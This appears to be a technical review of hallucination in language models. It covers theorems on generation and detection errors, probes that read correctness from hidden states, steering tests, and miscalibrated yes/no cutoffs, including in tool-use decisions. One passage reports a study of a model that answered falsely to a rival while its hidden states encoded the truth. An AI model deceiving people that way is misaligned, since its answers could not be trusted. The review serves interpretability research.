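Take a finite set of plausible strings, and divide it into valid strings V and errors E. A base model gives each string x a probability p̂(x), and its error rate, err, is the total probability that it gives to E. The training text follows a distribution p that contains only valid strings. The same model becomes a classifier by the rule that x is valid if p̂(x) is greater than 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of errors, and invalid otherwise. Half the test strings come from p and half are errors drawn at random, each equally likely. The classifier's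 error rate on this mixture is err_iiv, for "is it valid". Then for any base model

err ≥ 2·err_iiv − |V|/|E| − δ

where δ = |p̂(A) − p(A)| and A is the set of strings with p̂(x) above 1/|E|.

The proof adds the rates of the classifier's two kinds of mistake, accepting errors and rejecting valid strings. The model gives each accepted error a probability above 1/|E|, so the share of E that the classifier accepts is no larger than the total probability the model gives to those errors. The model gives each rejected valid string a probability of at most 1/|E|, so these strings have at most |V|/|E| in total. Any other probability the model puts on rejected strings falls on errors. The training distribution puts at most δ more probability on rejected strings than the model does. The two rates add up to 2·err_iiv, which therefore cannot exceed err + |V|/|E| + δ.

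For birthdays, for example, each person has one right date and 364 wrong ones, so |V|/|E| is about 0.003. If the classifier is wrong on 30% of the mixture and δ is 0.02, at least about 58% of the model's output will be errors.

The inequality also implies that a model with few generative errors must classify well if δ is small. This does not rule out the ChatGPT case, because the theorem's classifier is the model's own probability with a cutoff. That classifier resembles the direct test of grammar, and the theorem does not cover a model's reply to "True or False?". The errors it must reject are also drawn at random, so they are more like GPT-4's off-topic summaries than the subtle ones. The condition on δ matters because a model that writes only "I don't know" makes no errors and still rejects nearly every true sentence. Its δ is close to 1, so the inequality does not limit its classification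 errors. Kalai and colleagues argue that δ is small after pretraining.

The inequality also works in only one direction. If err_iiv is zero, err can take any value, so the theorem allows a model to classify every statement correctly and still generate many errors.

The second result seems to point the other way. Karbasi, Sous and colleagues (2025), in *(Im)possibility of Automated Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models*, ask whether any procedure could detect false output after seeing only true statements. In their setup, there is a countable collection of possible "languages", each a set of statements that might be the true ones. An adversary picks one language, K, and presents its members one at a time in any order. It also picks a set G, representing everything the language model might output. The detector can check whether particular statements are in G. It succeeds if, after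 some finite number of steps, its verdict on whether G lies wholly inside K is correct and stays correct. They prove that a detector exists for a collection if and only if some procedure can identify K from the same examples, also settling on the correct answer after finitely many steps. Dana Angluin showed in 1980 that very few collections allow this.

A simple collection of languages shows how detection fails. Let the possible languages be the set of all positive whole numbers and, for each n, the set of numbers from 1 to n. Let G be all positive whole numbers. The adversary repeats 1 until the detector reports that G contains errors. The detector must eventually do so, because K might be just {1}. The adversary then adds 2 and repeats 1 and 2 until the detector reports errors again, then adds 3, and so on. The full sequence lists every positive whole number, so K equals G and G contains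 no errors, yet the detector reports errors infinitely often. Karbasi and colleagues instead use the multiples of each whole number as their illustration. This does not work, because the greatest common divisor of the examples settles on the right number after finitely many steps, which identifies K.

Detection becomes possible for every countable collection when the detector is also given labelled errors. If the adversary must present all possible statements, each marked true or false, the detector can report that G is free of errors until a statement marked false turns up in G, which will happen after finitely many steps if G contains an error. Karbasi and colleagues take this as theoretical support for training on human feedback, which supplies such labels.

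Kleinberg and Mullainathan showed in 2024 that, in this framework, a procedure can learn to produce new valid statements from positive examples alone, for any countable collection of infinite languages. So for most collections, valid generation is possible but detection is not. This does not contradict the inequality for base models, because Kleinberg and Mullainathan's generator may keep to a narrow part of the language, while Kalai and colleagues consider models that match the whole distribution of their training text. It also does not explain why ChatGPT rejected its own sum, because Karbasi and colleagues' detector must judge everything a model could ever output, while ChatGPT had only one statement to check.

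## Reading unspoken answers from hidden states

According to the theorem of Karbasi and colleagues, a detector of false output generally needs labelled examples of errors. Researchers provide these examples when they train correctness probes on a model's hidden states for right and wrong answers. If a probe can distinguish right answers from wrong ones where every score taken from the model's output fails, the model seems to contain an answer that it does not express. But the probe may have succeeded for another reason, and the model may not use the information that the probe found.

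### Building a correctness probe

*LUMOS* (2026) describes a typical recipe. For each question, the researcher takes one correct answer and one incorrect answer, preferably a mistake the model itself has made. The model reads the question followed by one of the answers, and the researcher saves the hidden state at the last token of the answer in every layer. For each layer, the researcher then fits a logistic regression, which computes

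P(correct | h) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(w · h + b)))

where h is the hidden state, w is a list of weights, one for each number in h, and b is a constant. Training adjusts w and b until right answers get high values and wrong answers low ones. The weights define a direction in the space of hidden states, and the probe's score rises as a hidden state moves along it. The researcher keeps the layer that does best on a development set and tests that probe on questions it has not seen.

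The wrong answers used in training largely determine what the probe learns. Gekhman and colleagues describe two problems. If researchers invent the wrong answers, the model will give most of them a low probability, and the probe can succeed by learning which answers are probable. If researchers instead let the model answer each question once and mark the results, most right answers will come from questions the model can answer and most wrong ones from questions it cannot, so the probe may learn to recognise hard questions. Gekhman and colleagues trained only on questions that the model answered correctly with greedy decoding. They used that answer as the right example, then sampled 200 more at a temperature of 2 and picked one of the wrong ones at random.

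How well a probe works also depends on which token it reads. In *LLMs Know More Than They Show*, Orgad, Toker and colleagues (2024) had four models with 7 or 8 billion parameters generate free-form answers on ten datasets, then trained probes to predict whether each answer was correct. Earlier studies usually read the last token of the whole reply, but this study read the last token of the exact answer, such as "Hartford" in "The capital of Connecticut is Hartford, an iconic city". The table compares the AUC of these probes with the best of six scores computed from the model's output, including its probability of calling its own answer true.

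| Model and dataset | Best output score | Probe before the answer | Probe on the last token | Probe on the exact answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B-Instruct, trivia | 0.75 | 0.76 | 0.71 | 0.85 |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct, pronouns | 0.59 | 0.82 | 0.82 | 0.92 |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct, mathematics | 0.71 | 0.72 | 0.74 | 0.92 |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct, trivia | 0.79 | 0.77 | 0.81 | 0.83 |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct, pronouns | 0.63 | 0.80 | 0.86 | 0.93 |
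| Llama-3-8B-Instruct, mathematics | 0.89 | 0.72 | 0.82 | 0.95 |

The probe that reads the end of the question has no access to the answer the model will write, yet it predicts success with an AUC between 0.72 and 0.82. It probably detects something like difficulty, and some of the signal at the exact answer may come from the same source. The probes also failed to transfer between tasks that need different skills, where they did no better than output-based scores. Orgad and colleagues conclude that the models have several skill-specific signals of correctness rather than a single general signal.

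They also report that a probe can pick out the right answer to a question that the model often gets wrong. Gekhman and colleagues point out that a high AUC across questions would not show this by itself, because a model's hidden states can indicate that an answer is doubtful without containing any information about the right one.

### Ranking every candidate

Gekhman and colleagues therefore compare answers to the same question. Take a question q with a set of right answers A and a set of wrong answers W, and any score S that uses the model to rate an answer. Then

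K = (number of pairs with S(q, a) > S(q, w)) / (|A| × |W|)

where each pair consists of one right answer a and one wrong answer w. K is the AUC for a single question, except that ties earn nothing. A stricter measure, K*, is 1 if every pair is in the right order and 0 otherwise. The full definition also averages K over different wordings of the question, but the experiments used only one wording.

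A model has hidden knowledge of a set of facts if some score computed from its hidden states gives a higher average K than any score computed from its output probabilities, and the difference is statistically significant.

On the Volvo B58 question, the probe did better than the three output-based readouts described earlier. The table shows how each of the four scores ranks Gemma-2-9B's six candidates.

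| Candidate | Whole-answer probability | Length-normalised probability | Verification | Probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Volvo Buses (right) | 6 | 6 | 1 (tied) | 1 |
| Volvo (right) | 2 | 3 | 4 | 2 |
| BMW | 1 | 1 | 3 | 5 |
| BMW Group | 3 | 2 | 1 (tied) | 3 |
| BMW engines | 5 | 5 | 5 | 4 |
| Stellantis | 4 | 4 | 6 | 6 |
| **K** | **0.375** | **0.25** | **0.625** | **1** |

Verification ties on one of the eight pairs, while the probe orders all of them correctly, though not by much. The probe gave "Volvo" a score of 0.080 and "BMW Group" 0.065. Its highest score was 0.465, for "Volvo Buses", so a cutoff of 0.5 would have rejected all six answers. K depends only on the order of the scores, not on a cutoff.

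The main experiment used about 1,700 test questions. The candidates for each question were the greedy answer and the 1,000 sampled answers. Gekhman and colleagues added the dataset's expected answer when no sample matched it, which was the case for 64% of the questions.

The probe had a higher average K than all three output-based scores for every combination of the three models and four kinds of question. Verification was always the best of those three scores. The probe's K was higher than that of the best output-based score by 57% for Gemma-2-9B, 48% for Mistral-7B and 14% for Llama-3-8B. For Qwen3-32B, with only 200 sampled answers per question, it was 12.5% higher.

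K cannot exceed 1, so an average advantage of 57% means that, on at least one kind of question, verification by Gemma put at most 64% of pairs in the right order. The pairs are hard because the model generated the wrong answers itself. Qwen's small gap is weak evidence that larger models have smaller gaps, because Llama-3-8B has nearly the same gap at a quarter of the size. Gekhman and colleagues suggest that post-training may concentrate the probability on one answer, or favour fluent answers over accurate ones, but they did not test either idea.

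For 56% of the questions, all 1,000 sampled answers were wrong. In about one in six of these, or 9% of all questions, the probe still ranked the expected answer above every wrong candidate. Luck is an unlikely explanation, because the number of answers that Gekhman and colleagues had to mark implies more than a hundred distinct candidates for a typical question about someone's spouse, and a random ranking would seldom put the right one first. The 9% fell to 7.2% when they also required that the model give the expected answer a probability below 0.01.

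The probe is still a poor way to find answers. The sampled answer with the highest probe score was right 23.7% of the time, compared with 21.2% for greedy decoding. The samples included a right answer for 44.3% of the questions, so the probe scored a wrong answer highest on nearly half of those. Always including the expected answer among the candidates raised the probe's accuracy to 32.0%.

A high K does not guarantee a correct first choice because, as in forced choice, the chance of picking the right answer falls as the list of candidates grows. K also depends on how highly every correct wording ranks, but a search needs only one correct answer at the top. If a question has two right and three wrong candidates, the order right, wrong, wrong, wrong, right ranks three of the six right-wrong pairs correctly and gives a correct first choice. The order wrong, right, right, wrong, wrong ranks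 four pairs correctly but gives a wrong first choice. Gemma had the largest gap in K but gained the least from choosing by probe, going from 22.7% to 23.7%.

### What training gives the probe

A probe learns from labelled examples that the model never sees, which can by itself create a gap between the probe's answers and the model's. *Structured but Silent* (Choo, Song and colleagues, 2026) includes enough comparisons to estimate the size of this effect. Its probes predict what a user's request requires, which an AI system must determine before choosing a tool.

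In a study by Choo and colleagues, each request has three labels, which record whether it needs outside information, whether it needs calculation or other processing, and whether it changes anything in the world. "What is Cristiano Ronaldo's current club?" needs only outside information, while a request to find this month's utility bills and pay the largest one involves all three. For four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, the researchers trained probes on 1,600 requests to predict the labels from the hidden state at the last token of the prompt, before the model wrote anything. The probes got all three labels right for 92.5% to 94.8% of 920 new requests. When the models were given the definitions and four worked examples and asked to state the labels themselves, they got all three right for 54.3% to 69.5%.

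For Llama-3.1-8B, the probe scored 94.0% and the model's own classification scored 68.0%. A classifier trained on the same 1,600 examples, using only words and short strings of letters and with no access to the model, scored 86.0%. That closes 18 points of the 26-point gap, so most of the gap can come from learning how Choo and colleagues apply their labels, which is easier to learn from 1,600 examples than from four.

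The results for separate labels also support this. Llama was almost as accurate as its probe on the fairly plain question of whether a request changes the world (98.0% against 99.2%), but much less accurate than the probe on whether a request needs outside information (78.8% against 97.3%). Under the definitions, a request for a fact the model already knows does not need outside information, and people could reasonably disagree about which facts those are.

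The hidden states did contain information beyond the wording of the requests. Choo and colleagues also tested the probes on 220 requests with misleading cues, which GPT-5 generated and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5 screened. One request states that a report called "Current Stock" lists 44 USB-C cables, then asks how many cables are in the report. The title suggests that the model needs to search live data, but the request already contains the answer. Probes got all three labels right for 58% to 62% of these requests, and the text classifiers for 36% to 39%. Choo and colleagues did not test how the models themselves classified these requests, so it is unclear whether the cues would have misled them. They acknowledge that the probe and the prompt have different forms of access to the model, and that other prompts or training might close the gap.

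### What the probe may be reading

Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026), in *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?*, asked whether probes are needed when a model writes its own answers. They gave models the premises of logical arguments and had them write the conclusions. They trained probes to predict whether each conclusion was right, and compared the probes with a classifier that used ten features of the visible text, such as its length, format and completeness.

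When Villuri and colleagues marked answers by keyword overlap with the expected conclusion, the ten text features had an AUC of 0.870 on new kinds of argument and the probes had 0.856. When two language models marked the answers more strictly, the text features scored 0.947 and the probes 0.818 for a model with 4 billion parameters. Adding the probes' features to the text features gave no improvement. The models mostly failed by writing fragments or half a conclusion, so the errors were visible in the text.

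Marking answers by keyword can create a signal for a probe to find. If a rambling answer that repeats the premises counts as correct because it happens to contain the right words, correctness depends partly on length and vocabulary. Hidden states reflect both, so a probe will predict the label without any information about logic. The effect persisted when Villuri and colleagues tested on new kinds of argument. Under the stricter marking, the share of correct answers fell from 15.7% to 5.5%.

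The audit also found that, before the model answered, four measures of difficulty, including the number of premises and prompt length, predicted its success better than any probe did. It concludes that a probe's success in this setting cannot demonstrate hidden information, though the hidden states may still contain some. In the audit's yes/no experiment, where a one-word answer leaves no such cues, most of the information that probes found was already in the model's output scores.

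Kirin (2026), in *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models*, found similar problems with a 2.6-billion-parameter model that runs its layers four times for each token. In an early test, Kirin cut each response just before the line labeled "final answer" and had a probe predict whether the final answer would be right. But 56% of the responses that could be graded had already stated the correct conclusion before the cut.

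Kirin then read only the first 48 tokens of reasoning, from answers that had not yet stated a conclusion. On logic puzzles, the probe had an AUC of 0.758, compared with 0.515 for the probabilities of the sampled tokens. On 1,164 further questions, those probabilities and simple facts about the question predicted success about as well as the hidden states did. To check that the probe wasn't just detecting question difficulty, Kirin compared right and wrong answers to the same question. The probe scored the right answer higher in 74% of 73 pairs, a sample small enough that the true rate could plausibly lie anywhere from the mid-60s to the mid-80s. On a second set of questions, a language model fine-tuned to judge the same visible text did about as well as the probe.

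Hidden states also reflect many features of the input that have nothing to do with correctness. In *GRADE*, Wang, Liang and colleagues (2026) plotted the last-layer hidden states of a model that answered questions with and without retrieved documents. The two conditions formed separate clusters, but right and wrong answers were mixed together. A two-dimensional plot of thousands of numbers mostly shows the largest differences, so a trained probe could still find a smaller one linked to correctness. But if right answers come with documents more often in the training data, the probe may learn to detect the documents instead.

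Gekhman and colleagues' design handles several of these objections well.

| Objection | How the design deals with it |
|---|---|
| The probe recognises hard questions | Fully. K compares only answers to the same question. |
| The probe learned facts in training | Fully. Training and test questions share no people, companies or works. Classifiers trained only on the text of the answers scored 49% to 51% on new questions, where chance is 50% and the probe scored 64%. |
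| The probe reads how probable an answer is | Largely. Probability is one of the rival scores, and adding unsampled answers never improved its K*. |
| Marking by keywords creates a signal | Largely. A language model marked the answers, and its accuracy was above 99% in a human check. |
| The probe reads length or format | Partly. The answers are short names, but no baseline used length or format. |
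| Output-based scores had a fair chance | Partly. The study tried three scores, none of them trained. |
| The model uses the information | Not at all. The study did not alter any hidden states. |

The objection about format bears on the 9%. In training, every right answer matched the dataset's spelling of a name exactly, while the wrong ones came from sampling at a high temperature. In the test, Gekhman and colleagues added the expected answer in the dataset's spelling, so a probe that had learned to favour tidy, complete names would rank many of the added answers highly. The failure of the text-only classifiers counts against this explanation, since some of them could have picked up on the form of a name, but only through word counts or averaged token representations. A classifier using features like those of Villuri and colleagues would test the explanation more directly and be easy to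 run.

The comparison with output-based scores is harder to settle. The definition of hidden knowledge requires the probe to beat every possible function of the output probabilities, and no study can try them all. The probe was also trained on 2,000 labelled questions, which the output scores did not use. A fairer comparison would train a classifier on the same questions with the output scores as its input. Shifting a yes/no cutoff would not change K, because adding the same amount to every candidate's score preserves their order.

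### Decodable and used

Even if every objection to the probe had an answer, the model might still not use the information. At the last layer, for instance, the logit margin between two answer tokens is

m = u · h

where u is the difference between the output weights for the two tokens. Researchers can test whether a direction d affects the answer by steering, which means adding a multiple of it to the hidden state. The margin becomes

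m′ = u · h + α(u · d)

where α is the size of the change. If u and d are at right angles, u · d is zero, and the answer stays the same however large α is. A probe could separate right from wrong answers perfectly along d, and the output would not depend on it. In earlier layers the effect is harder to predict, since later layers can transform whatever is added, so researchers have to run the model and watch what it writes.

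*The Confidence Manifold* (2026) reports such a test on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions. It derives a correctness direction from 200 questions and steers the model along it on the other 617. This had a statistically significant effect on the share of correct answers. Steering along a random direction changed the share by −0.8 percentage points, and steering at right angles to the learned direction changed it by −0.3, neither of which was significant. The random directions show that not every disturbance of that size has this effect. But the study counted an answer as correct if it shared more words with the listed right answers than with the listed wrong ones. Villuri and colleagues criticise this kind of marking, and steering may have changed the wording of the answers more than their factual content.

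In *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026), a probe could read the truth perfectly from the hidden states of a model that answered every question falsely when dealing with a rival. Steering along the probe's direction at four small doses, with 1,000 trials each, did not consistently change how often the model told the truth. The study notes that this rate was already zero, so only an increase could have shown up. The doses may also have been too small to change answers that were far from flipping. Kirin's attempts to improve answers also failed, including steering along probe directions, though he cautions that these failures do not rule out other methods.

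Failures like these are weak evidence that a model ignores the information, because the best direction for reading a property may not be the best for changing it. Suppose a hidden state has two numbers, t + n and n, where t is +1 for a true statement and −1 for a false one, and n is unrelated variation, such as the topic. A good probe subtracts the second number from the first to get t, so its direction is (1, −1). But true and false statements differ on average only in the first number, so the difference between their means points along (1, 0). Steering along the probe's direction also changes the second number, which is unrelated to truth.

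*Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (2026) finds this pattern. It compares a range of directions, from one that corrects for such unrelated variation to the plain difference between means, and adjusts the steering strength for each so that the side effects are equal. For truthfulness and sentiment, the best direction for probing was not the best for steering in any model. Steering worked better with directions closer to the difference between means, and the best directions for probing and steering differed in 59 of 60 combinations of layer, model and concept. A researcher who steers only along a probe's weights may therefore miss an effect that another direction would reveal.

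A more basic difficulty with Gekhman and colleagues' result is that their probe reads a hidden state the model computes after reading both the question and a candidate answer. The judgement that "Volvo Buses" is right may form only once those words are in the input. To write "Volvo Buses" unprompted, the model would need information favouring the answer's first token at the end of the question, before any candidate has appeared. Steering at the last token of a supplied answer comes too late to influence that choice. The 9% of questions therefore show that the model's states distinguish a right answer when the researcher supplies it, but not whether that answer was present in any form while the model was writing the wrong one. Gekhman and colleagues suggest that decoding methods that draw on internal signals might bring out such answers, and testing those methods on the same questions would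 help settle this.

Probes that read the end of the prompt avoid the timing problem. *Causal Tongue-Tie* (2026) uses 80 yes/no questions whose evidence contradicts common sense, such as a fictional world in which smoking prevents lung cancer. On eight models, a linear probe on the last token of the prompt recovered, at least 96.9% of the time, the answer that the evidence supports. The models' own answers were right 35% to 52.5% of the time. The study also reports that applying the model's output stage at the same layer did not yet turn this signal into an answer.

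A probe fitted only to the unusual questions could also succeed by reading the everyday answer and reversing it, because the right answer to these questions is always the opposite of the everyday one. Mixing in ordinary questions, where the evidence and common sense agree, would show whether a probe does this. A steering test could then show whether changing the signal the probe reads also changes the model's yes or no.

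## Correct judgements lost to a misplaced decision threshold

When a probe finds the right verdict in a model's hidden states but the model gives the wrong one, the information may have reached the output scores and been lost only because the cutoff was badly placed. This is a smaller fault than a verdict that never reaches the output scores, because a researcher could correct it by moving the cutoff. To tell the two faults apart, researchers have to measure the same verdict at each stage between the hidden states and the answer.

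Villuri and colleagues did this with questions that allow only a one-word answer, because they had found that errors in longer answers could be detected as well from the visible text as with probes. They used 600 short arguments, made by filling 30 logical structures with content from 20 subjects. The model read each argument's premises and a candidate conclusion, and had to answer YES or NO to whether the conclusion followed. Every argument appeared once with its true conclusion and once with a false one that differed in a single point of meaning. In 527 cases the false conclusion turned a statement into its opposite, and the rest swapped names or exchanged parts of a sentence. For example, one true conclusion was that an application builds successfully and a testing system marks a module as tested. In the false version, the module builds successfully and the system marks the application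 as tested.

Qwen3-0.6B, an Alibaba model with 0.6 billion parameters, answered YES to all 1,200 conclusions, so its accuracy was exactly 50%. It also answered YES to 503 more false conclusions that a program generated from fixed rules, and changing the order of the two options in the prompt made no difference. When Villuri and colleagues negated the question, so that NO became the right answer for valid conclusions, accuracy fell to 38%. The model answered NO 40 times, but 32 of those answers were to false conclusions, as if the question had not been negated.

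When a model answers YES every time, d′ and c have no finite values, but Villuri and colleagues could still measure its logit margin on every trial. The margins ranked valid conclusions above invalid ones with an AUC of 0.887. A linear probe on the hidden states reached an AUC of 0.964, and its yes/no verdicts were correct 89.8% of the time. The researchers trained the probe on 29 of the 30 logical structures and tested it on the one left out, repeating this for each structure.

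Much of the probe's success comes from how plausible a conclusion sounds on its own. A probe on the same model had an AUC of 0.817 without the premises and 0.828 with premises from another argument. But for false conclusions that use the same words in swapped roles, the probe without premises fell to 0.592, while the probe with premises reached 0.915. The hidden states therefore reflect whether a conclusion follows from its premises, but few of the false conclusions test this cleanly. The study reports these controls only for the probe, so it is unclear how much of the margin's 0.887 depends on logic.

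### From hidden state to answer

When the model must choose between YES and NO, its final hidden state determines the margin, and the sign of the margin determines the answer.

Neither step can add information about whether the conclusion is valid. Anyone who has the hidden state can calculate the margin and apply any rule for guessing validity from it, so guesses from the hidden state can be at least as good as guesses from the margin. For the same reason, guesses from the margin can be at least as good as guesses from the answer. Both steps can lose information, because many hidden states give the same margin and many margins give the same answer. The 0.6B model lost all the information about validity at the last step, because it always answered YES.

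This argument applies only to the final state at the position where the model answers. The probe on the 0.6B model instead read layer 18 at the answer token, so it was not guaranteed to beat the margin.

All 1,200 margins were above zero, and their mean was 4.6 standard deviations above it. The cutoff that best separated valid from invalid conclusions was 2.93. If that is close to the mean margin, the average margin was about 3.3 for valid conclusions and 2.5 for invalid ones. The probability of YES relative to NO would then be about 97% for valid conclusions and 93% for invalid ones. The model gave YES a lower probability on average when the conclusion was invalid, but always a higher probability than NO.

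In signal detection theory terms, the margins have a d′ of 1.72 and the criterion c is about −6. The criterion is further from zero than 4.6 because c is measured in units of the spread within each group of conclusions, which is smaller than the spread of all the margins together. Calculating c assumes that both groups are normally distributed with equal spread.

### Three diagnoses

If a model's answers to a yes/no question carry no information, the margin and a probe can help show why. Villuri and colleagues distinguish three cases.

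| Diagnosis | Margin | Probe | Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Miscalibration | Ranks right above wrong | Ranks right above wrong | Moving the cutoff restores accuracy |
| Misalignment | Near chance | Ranks right above wrong | Only access to the hidden states helps |
| Absence | Near chance | Near chance | Nothing helps |

On the logic task, the 0.6B model's main problem is miscalibration. The direction it uses to answer is also somewhat misaligned with the probe's direction, separating the groups by 1.72 standard deviations compared with the probe's 2.28. In the 4B version, both figures are 3.74.

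To test whether their method would give a negative result when it should, Villuri and colleagues built a maze task. An ant starts at the origin of a grid and makes a series of moves, such as 3 units left and then 2 up, and the candidate answer gives its final position. Each false position is the true end point of another trial, so the position alone doesn't indicate whether the answer is correct. A probe given only the position had an AUC of 0.500. The 0.6B model again answered YES to everything.

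On paths of four to six moves, the margin's AUC was 0.538 and the probe's was 0.581. The study treats this as evidence that the answer is absent from the hidden states. But with 1,600 trials, an AUC of 0.581 is higher than chance would normally produce, so the hidden states probably contain a trace of the answer, though even the best cutoff on the probe's score would get only about 56% of trials right. On paths of two or three moves, the margin's AUC was 0.587 and the probe's was 0.704. A better cutoff would again not help the margin much, while the probe could reach about 65%. These short paths are closer than the logic task to a case where the hidden states contain an answer that the output scores largely miss.

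The prediction that nothing helps when the information is absent is too strong if it includes further computation. A model that cannot work out the ant's position while reading the question might do so if it wrote down each move. A linear probe can also miss information that the hidden states hold in a more complicated form.

### Repairing the 0.6B model

If the cutoff is the problem, a single better cutoff should correct most of the errors. Villuri and colleagues fitted one cutoff to the margins from 29 logical structures and applied it to the thirtieth, again holding out each structure in turn. Accuracy rose from 50.0% to 81.0%. For two normal curves with equal spread and a d′ of 1.72, the best possible accuracy is Φ(1.72/2), or about 80%, so the fitted cutoff was about as accurate as the margins allowed.

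Putting the cutoff at the median of the margins, so that half the answers become NO, also gave 81.0% accuracy, without labelled examples. This requires knowing only that half the conclusions are valid, which researchers know in a designed experiment but often not in practice. Estimating the offset from prompts with placeholders instead of real arguments raised accuracy only to 55.9%. A cutoff fitted to one wording of the question gave 77% to 83% accuracy on wordings with a similar offset, but only 63% to 75% on others.

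Cacioli tested temperature as a possible way to shift a model's criterion, but it would not have helped, because dividing both logits by a temperature changes the size of the margin between them but not its sign.

Four worked examples in the prompt had nearly the same effect as the fitted cutoff. Accuracy rose to 81.4%, and the mean margin moved from 4.64 standard deviations above zero to 0.01. The AUC barely changed, from 0.880 to 0.893, so the examples mostly removed the small model's bias towards YES rather than teaching it how to judge arguments. They did change the order of some trials, as the rank correlation between margins with and without the examples was 0.79.

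Letting the model reason for up to 2,048 tokens before answering raised its accuracy to 90.2%, about the same as the probe's 89.8%. No cutoff on the original margins could reach that accuracy, so the reasoning must have added information to the output. Villuri and colleagues do not explain how the reasoning did this.

They also checked whether the offset explains why accuracy varies from prompt to prompt. They tested five models from three families with three wordings of the question, four pairs of answer labels and two option orders. In the 90 combinations whose labels had a relevant meaning, such as YES and NO, accuracy fell steadily as the offset grew (a rank correlation of −0.93) and was at chance once the offset exceeded about two standard deviations. The margins' AUC varied much less than accuracy did. For the 4B model, fitting a cutoff to each prompt reduced the standard deviation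 of accuracy across prompts from 0.107 to 0.022.

The 0.6B base model, which had not been trained to be agreeable, already answered YES nearly every time, with a mean margin 2.6 standard deviations above zero, so the offset did not come from that training. The 4B base model had almost no offset and was 91.4% accurate. Villuri and colleagues conclude that the offset occurs in small models and disappears as they get larger. Two base models from one family are weak evidence for that, and they used different prompt formats for the base and post-trained models they compared.

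### Faults that a new cutoff cannot repair

The other 30 combinations used arbitrary labels, such as "B" for a supported conclusion and "A" for an unsupported one. With one order of the options, the 4B model's margins had an AUC of 0.03, so they separated valid from invalid conclusions almost perfectly, but in the wrong direction. Moving the cutoff can't fix this, because no cutoff scores above 50%, and the model reaches 50% only by giving the same answer to every item. None of the three diagnoses covers this case, in which the margin contains the information but has the wrong sign.

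Laubrock (2026) objects more broadly in *Represented but misread* that below-chance sensitivity is common and that a misplaced cutoff cannot produce it. One of his tests used 748 pairs of true and false negated statements, such as "The city of Bokaro is not in China." A probe separated the true statements from the false ones perfectly in two base models, OLMo 2 (7 billion parameters) and Apertus (8 billion). Both models answered "False" almost every time, as they would with a bad cutoff, but the sensitivity (d′) of the scores behind those answers was only 0.80 in OLMo 2 and −0.88 in Apertus. The best cutoff would bring OLMo 2 to about 66% accuracy and could not lift Apertus above 50%.

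These cases are at least partly real misalignment. Laubrock offers a partial explanation. A probe he trained on ordinary statements ranked the negated ones backwards in both models. The direction that separated true from false ordinary statements seems to reflect whether a city and a country belong together, regardless of the "not". He did not test whether the models' answers followed this direction statement by statement.

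Training on example conversations raised d′ to 3.36 in OLMo 2 and to the highest measurable value, 4.54, in Apertus, while the probes still performed at ceiling. Laubrock then copied hidden states from the trained model into the base model at layer 16, only at the few tokens between the statement and the answer. On a subset of 300 pairs, this raised d′ from 0.63 to 3.26 in OLMo 2 and from −0.87 to 4.15 in Apertus, even though all later layers were still the base model's. This shows that the states at those positions control the answer, which a probe cannot show, but it does not identify the earlier computation that produced them.

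Larger models had a different problem in the logic task. Qwen3-8B was 84.8% accurate when it wrote its answer freely, compared with 93.2% for the 4B model, and 113 of its 1,200 responses contained neither YES nor NO. Reading the margin instead gave 94.3% accuracy with the ordinary cutoff at zero and 94.2% with a fitted cutoff. The improvement at 8B therefore came from using the margin in place of the written answer, and moving the cutoff added nothing.

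A probe of the hidden states brought a small further gain in every version of Qwen3 that had one. The probe's AUC exceeded the margin's by 0.076 at 0.6B, 0.010 at 4B and 0.008 at 8B, and the last two gaps are only just distinguishable from zero. At 4B, the probe was right on 52 of the 82 trials that the model got wrong. But its overall accuracy was 95.0%, so it was also wrong on about 30 trials that the model got right, and its net advantage was roughly 22 trials in 1,200.

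Villuri and colleagues tested only models of up to 8 billion parameters, on two artificial tasks in English. Stating that an argument is valid also differs from recalling a fact. A misplaced cutoff cannot explain the gap that Gekhman and colleagues found on factual questions, because that gap depends only on how the answers are ranked. Still, the logic task shows that comparing a probe only with a model's yes/no answers can greatly overstate the model's hidden knowledge.

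### Cutoffs in decisions to act

FlipAct, a test by Dong and colleagues, separates sensitivity from criterion in decisions about whether to use a tool. Each question describes a situation and a tool, and the model must judge whether using the tool is wise. For example, using a humidifier is wise in a very dry room but unwise in a dangerously wet one. Questions about the two rooms require the same knowledge of humidifiers, so a model can get both right only by taking the room into account.

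Each question has an evidence score, which a fixed rule calculates. The state of the room is a whole number v, with 0 as normal, and the tool changes it by some number of steps s. The score is how much closer to normal the tool brings the room:

ΔU = |v| − |v + s|

A very dry room is at −2, and a humidifier adds 2, so ΔU is 2 − 0 = 2 and the answer is Yes. A dangerously wet room is at 3, so the humidifier takes it to 5 and ΔU is −2. Dong and colleagues then fit a curve to how often a model says Yes at each score:

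P(Yes) = 1 / (1 + exp(−a(ΔU − τ)))

The slope a measures sensitivity, and τ is the score at which the model answers Yes half the time. The correct value of τ is zero for every model, whereas c has no such fixed zero point.

Among 44 open models with up to 70 billion parameters, 21 answered without reasoning and had a criterion the fit could determine well. Eighteen of these were conservative, meaning they answered Yes less often than the rule warranted. Sensitivity rose with size within a family, but the criterion was less predictable. Two releases of Mistral-Small-24B had criteria of +2.18 and −1.10.

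To separate caution from a bias toward the word "No", Dong and colleagues also asked reversed questions, such as whether using the tool would be a mistake, where No means that the model should act. Bias toward No accounted for nearly all of the apparent caution in four of the 16 models they tested this way, while the other twelve stayed conservative after correcting for it. The 0.6B model's YES answers in the logic task could likewise reflect a bias toward the word, a low standard for accepting conclusions, or both.

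Dong and colleagues moved the criterion by steering, then trained four models to imitate steered copies of themselves. In Qwen3-8B this changed τ from +2.33 to −2.11 and *a* from 0.47 to 0.55. Sensitivity did not change significantly in any of the four, though a modest change remains possible in two. Most of the shift was again a greater preference for Yes.

The gain in accuracy was only one to five percentage points, compared with 17 to 24 points from training the same models on the correct answers. A better cutoff can recover only as much accuracy as the model's sensitivity allows. It recovered 31 points in the logic task because the 0.6B model had fairly good sensitivity and an extreme offset. The best direction for steering also depends on the model's starting point. Steering five models towards acting lowered balanced accuracy, the average of the success rates for acting and for holding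 back, on 12 of 25 combinations of model and benchmark. When Dong and colleagues chose the direction and strength from 50 labelled examples of each benchmark, balanced accuracy fell on only one combination. Adding a constant to the score of the answer token, which needs no access to hidden states, did at least as well on 19 of the 20 combinations where it was possible.

### Comparison with cautious human observers

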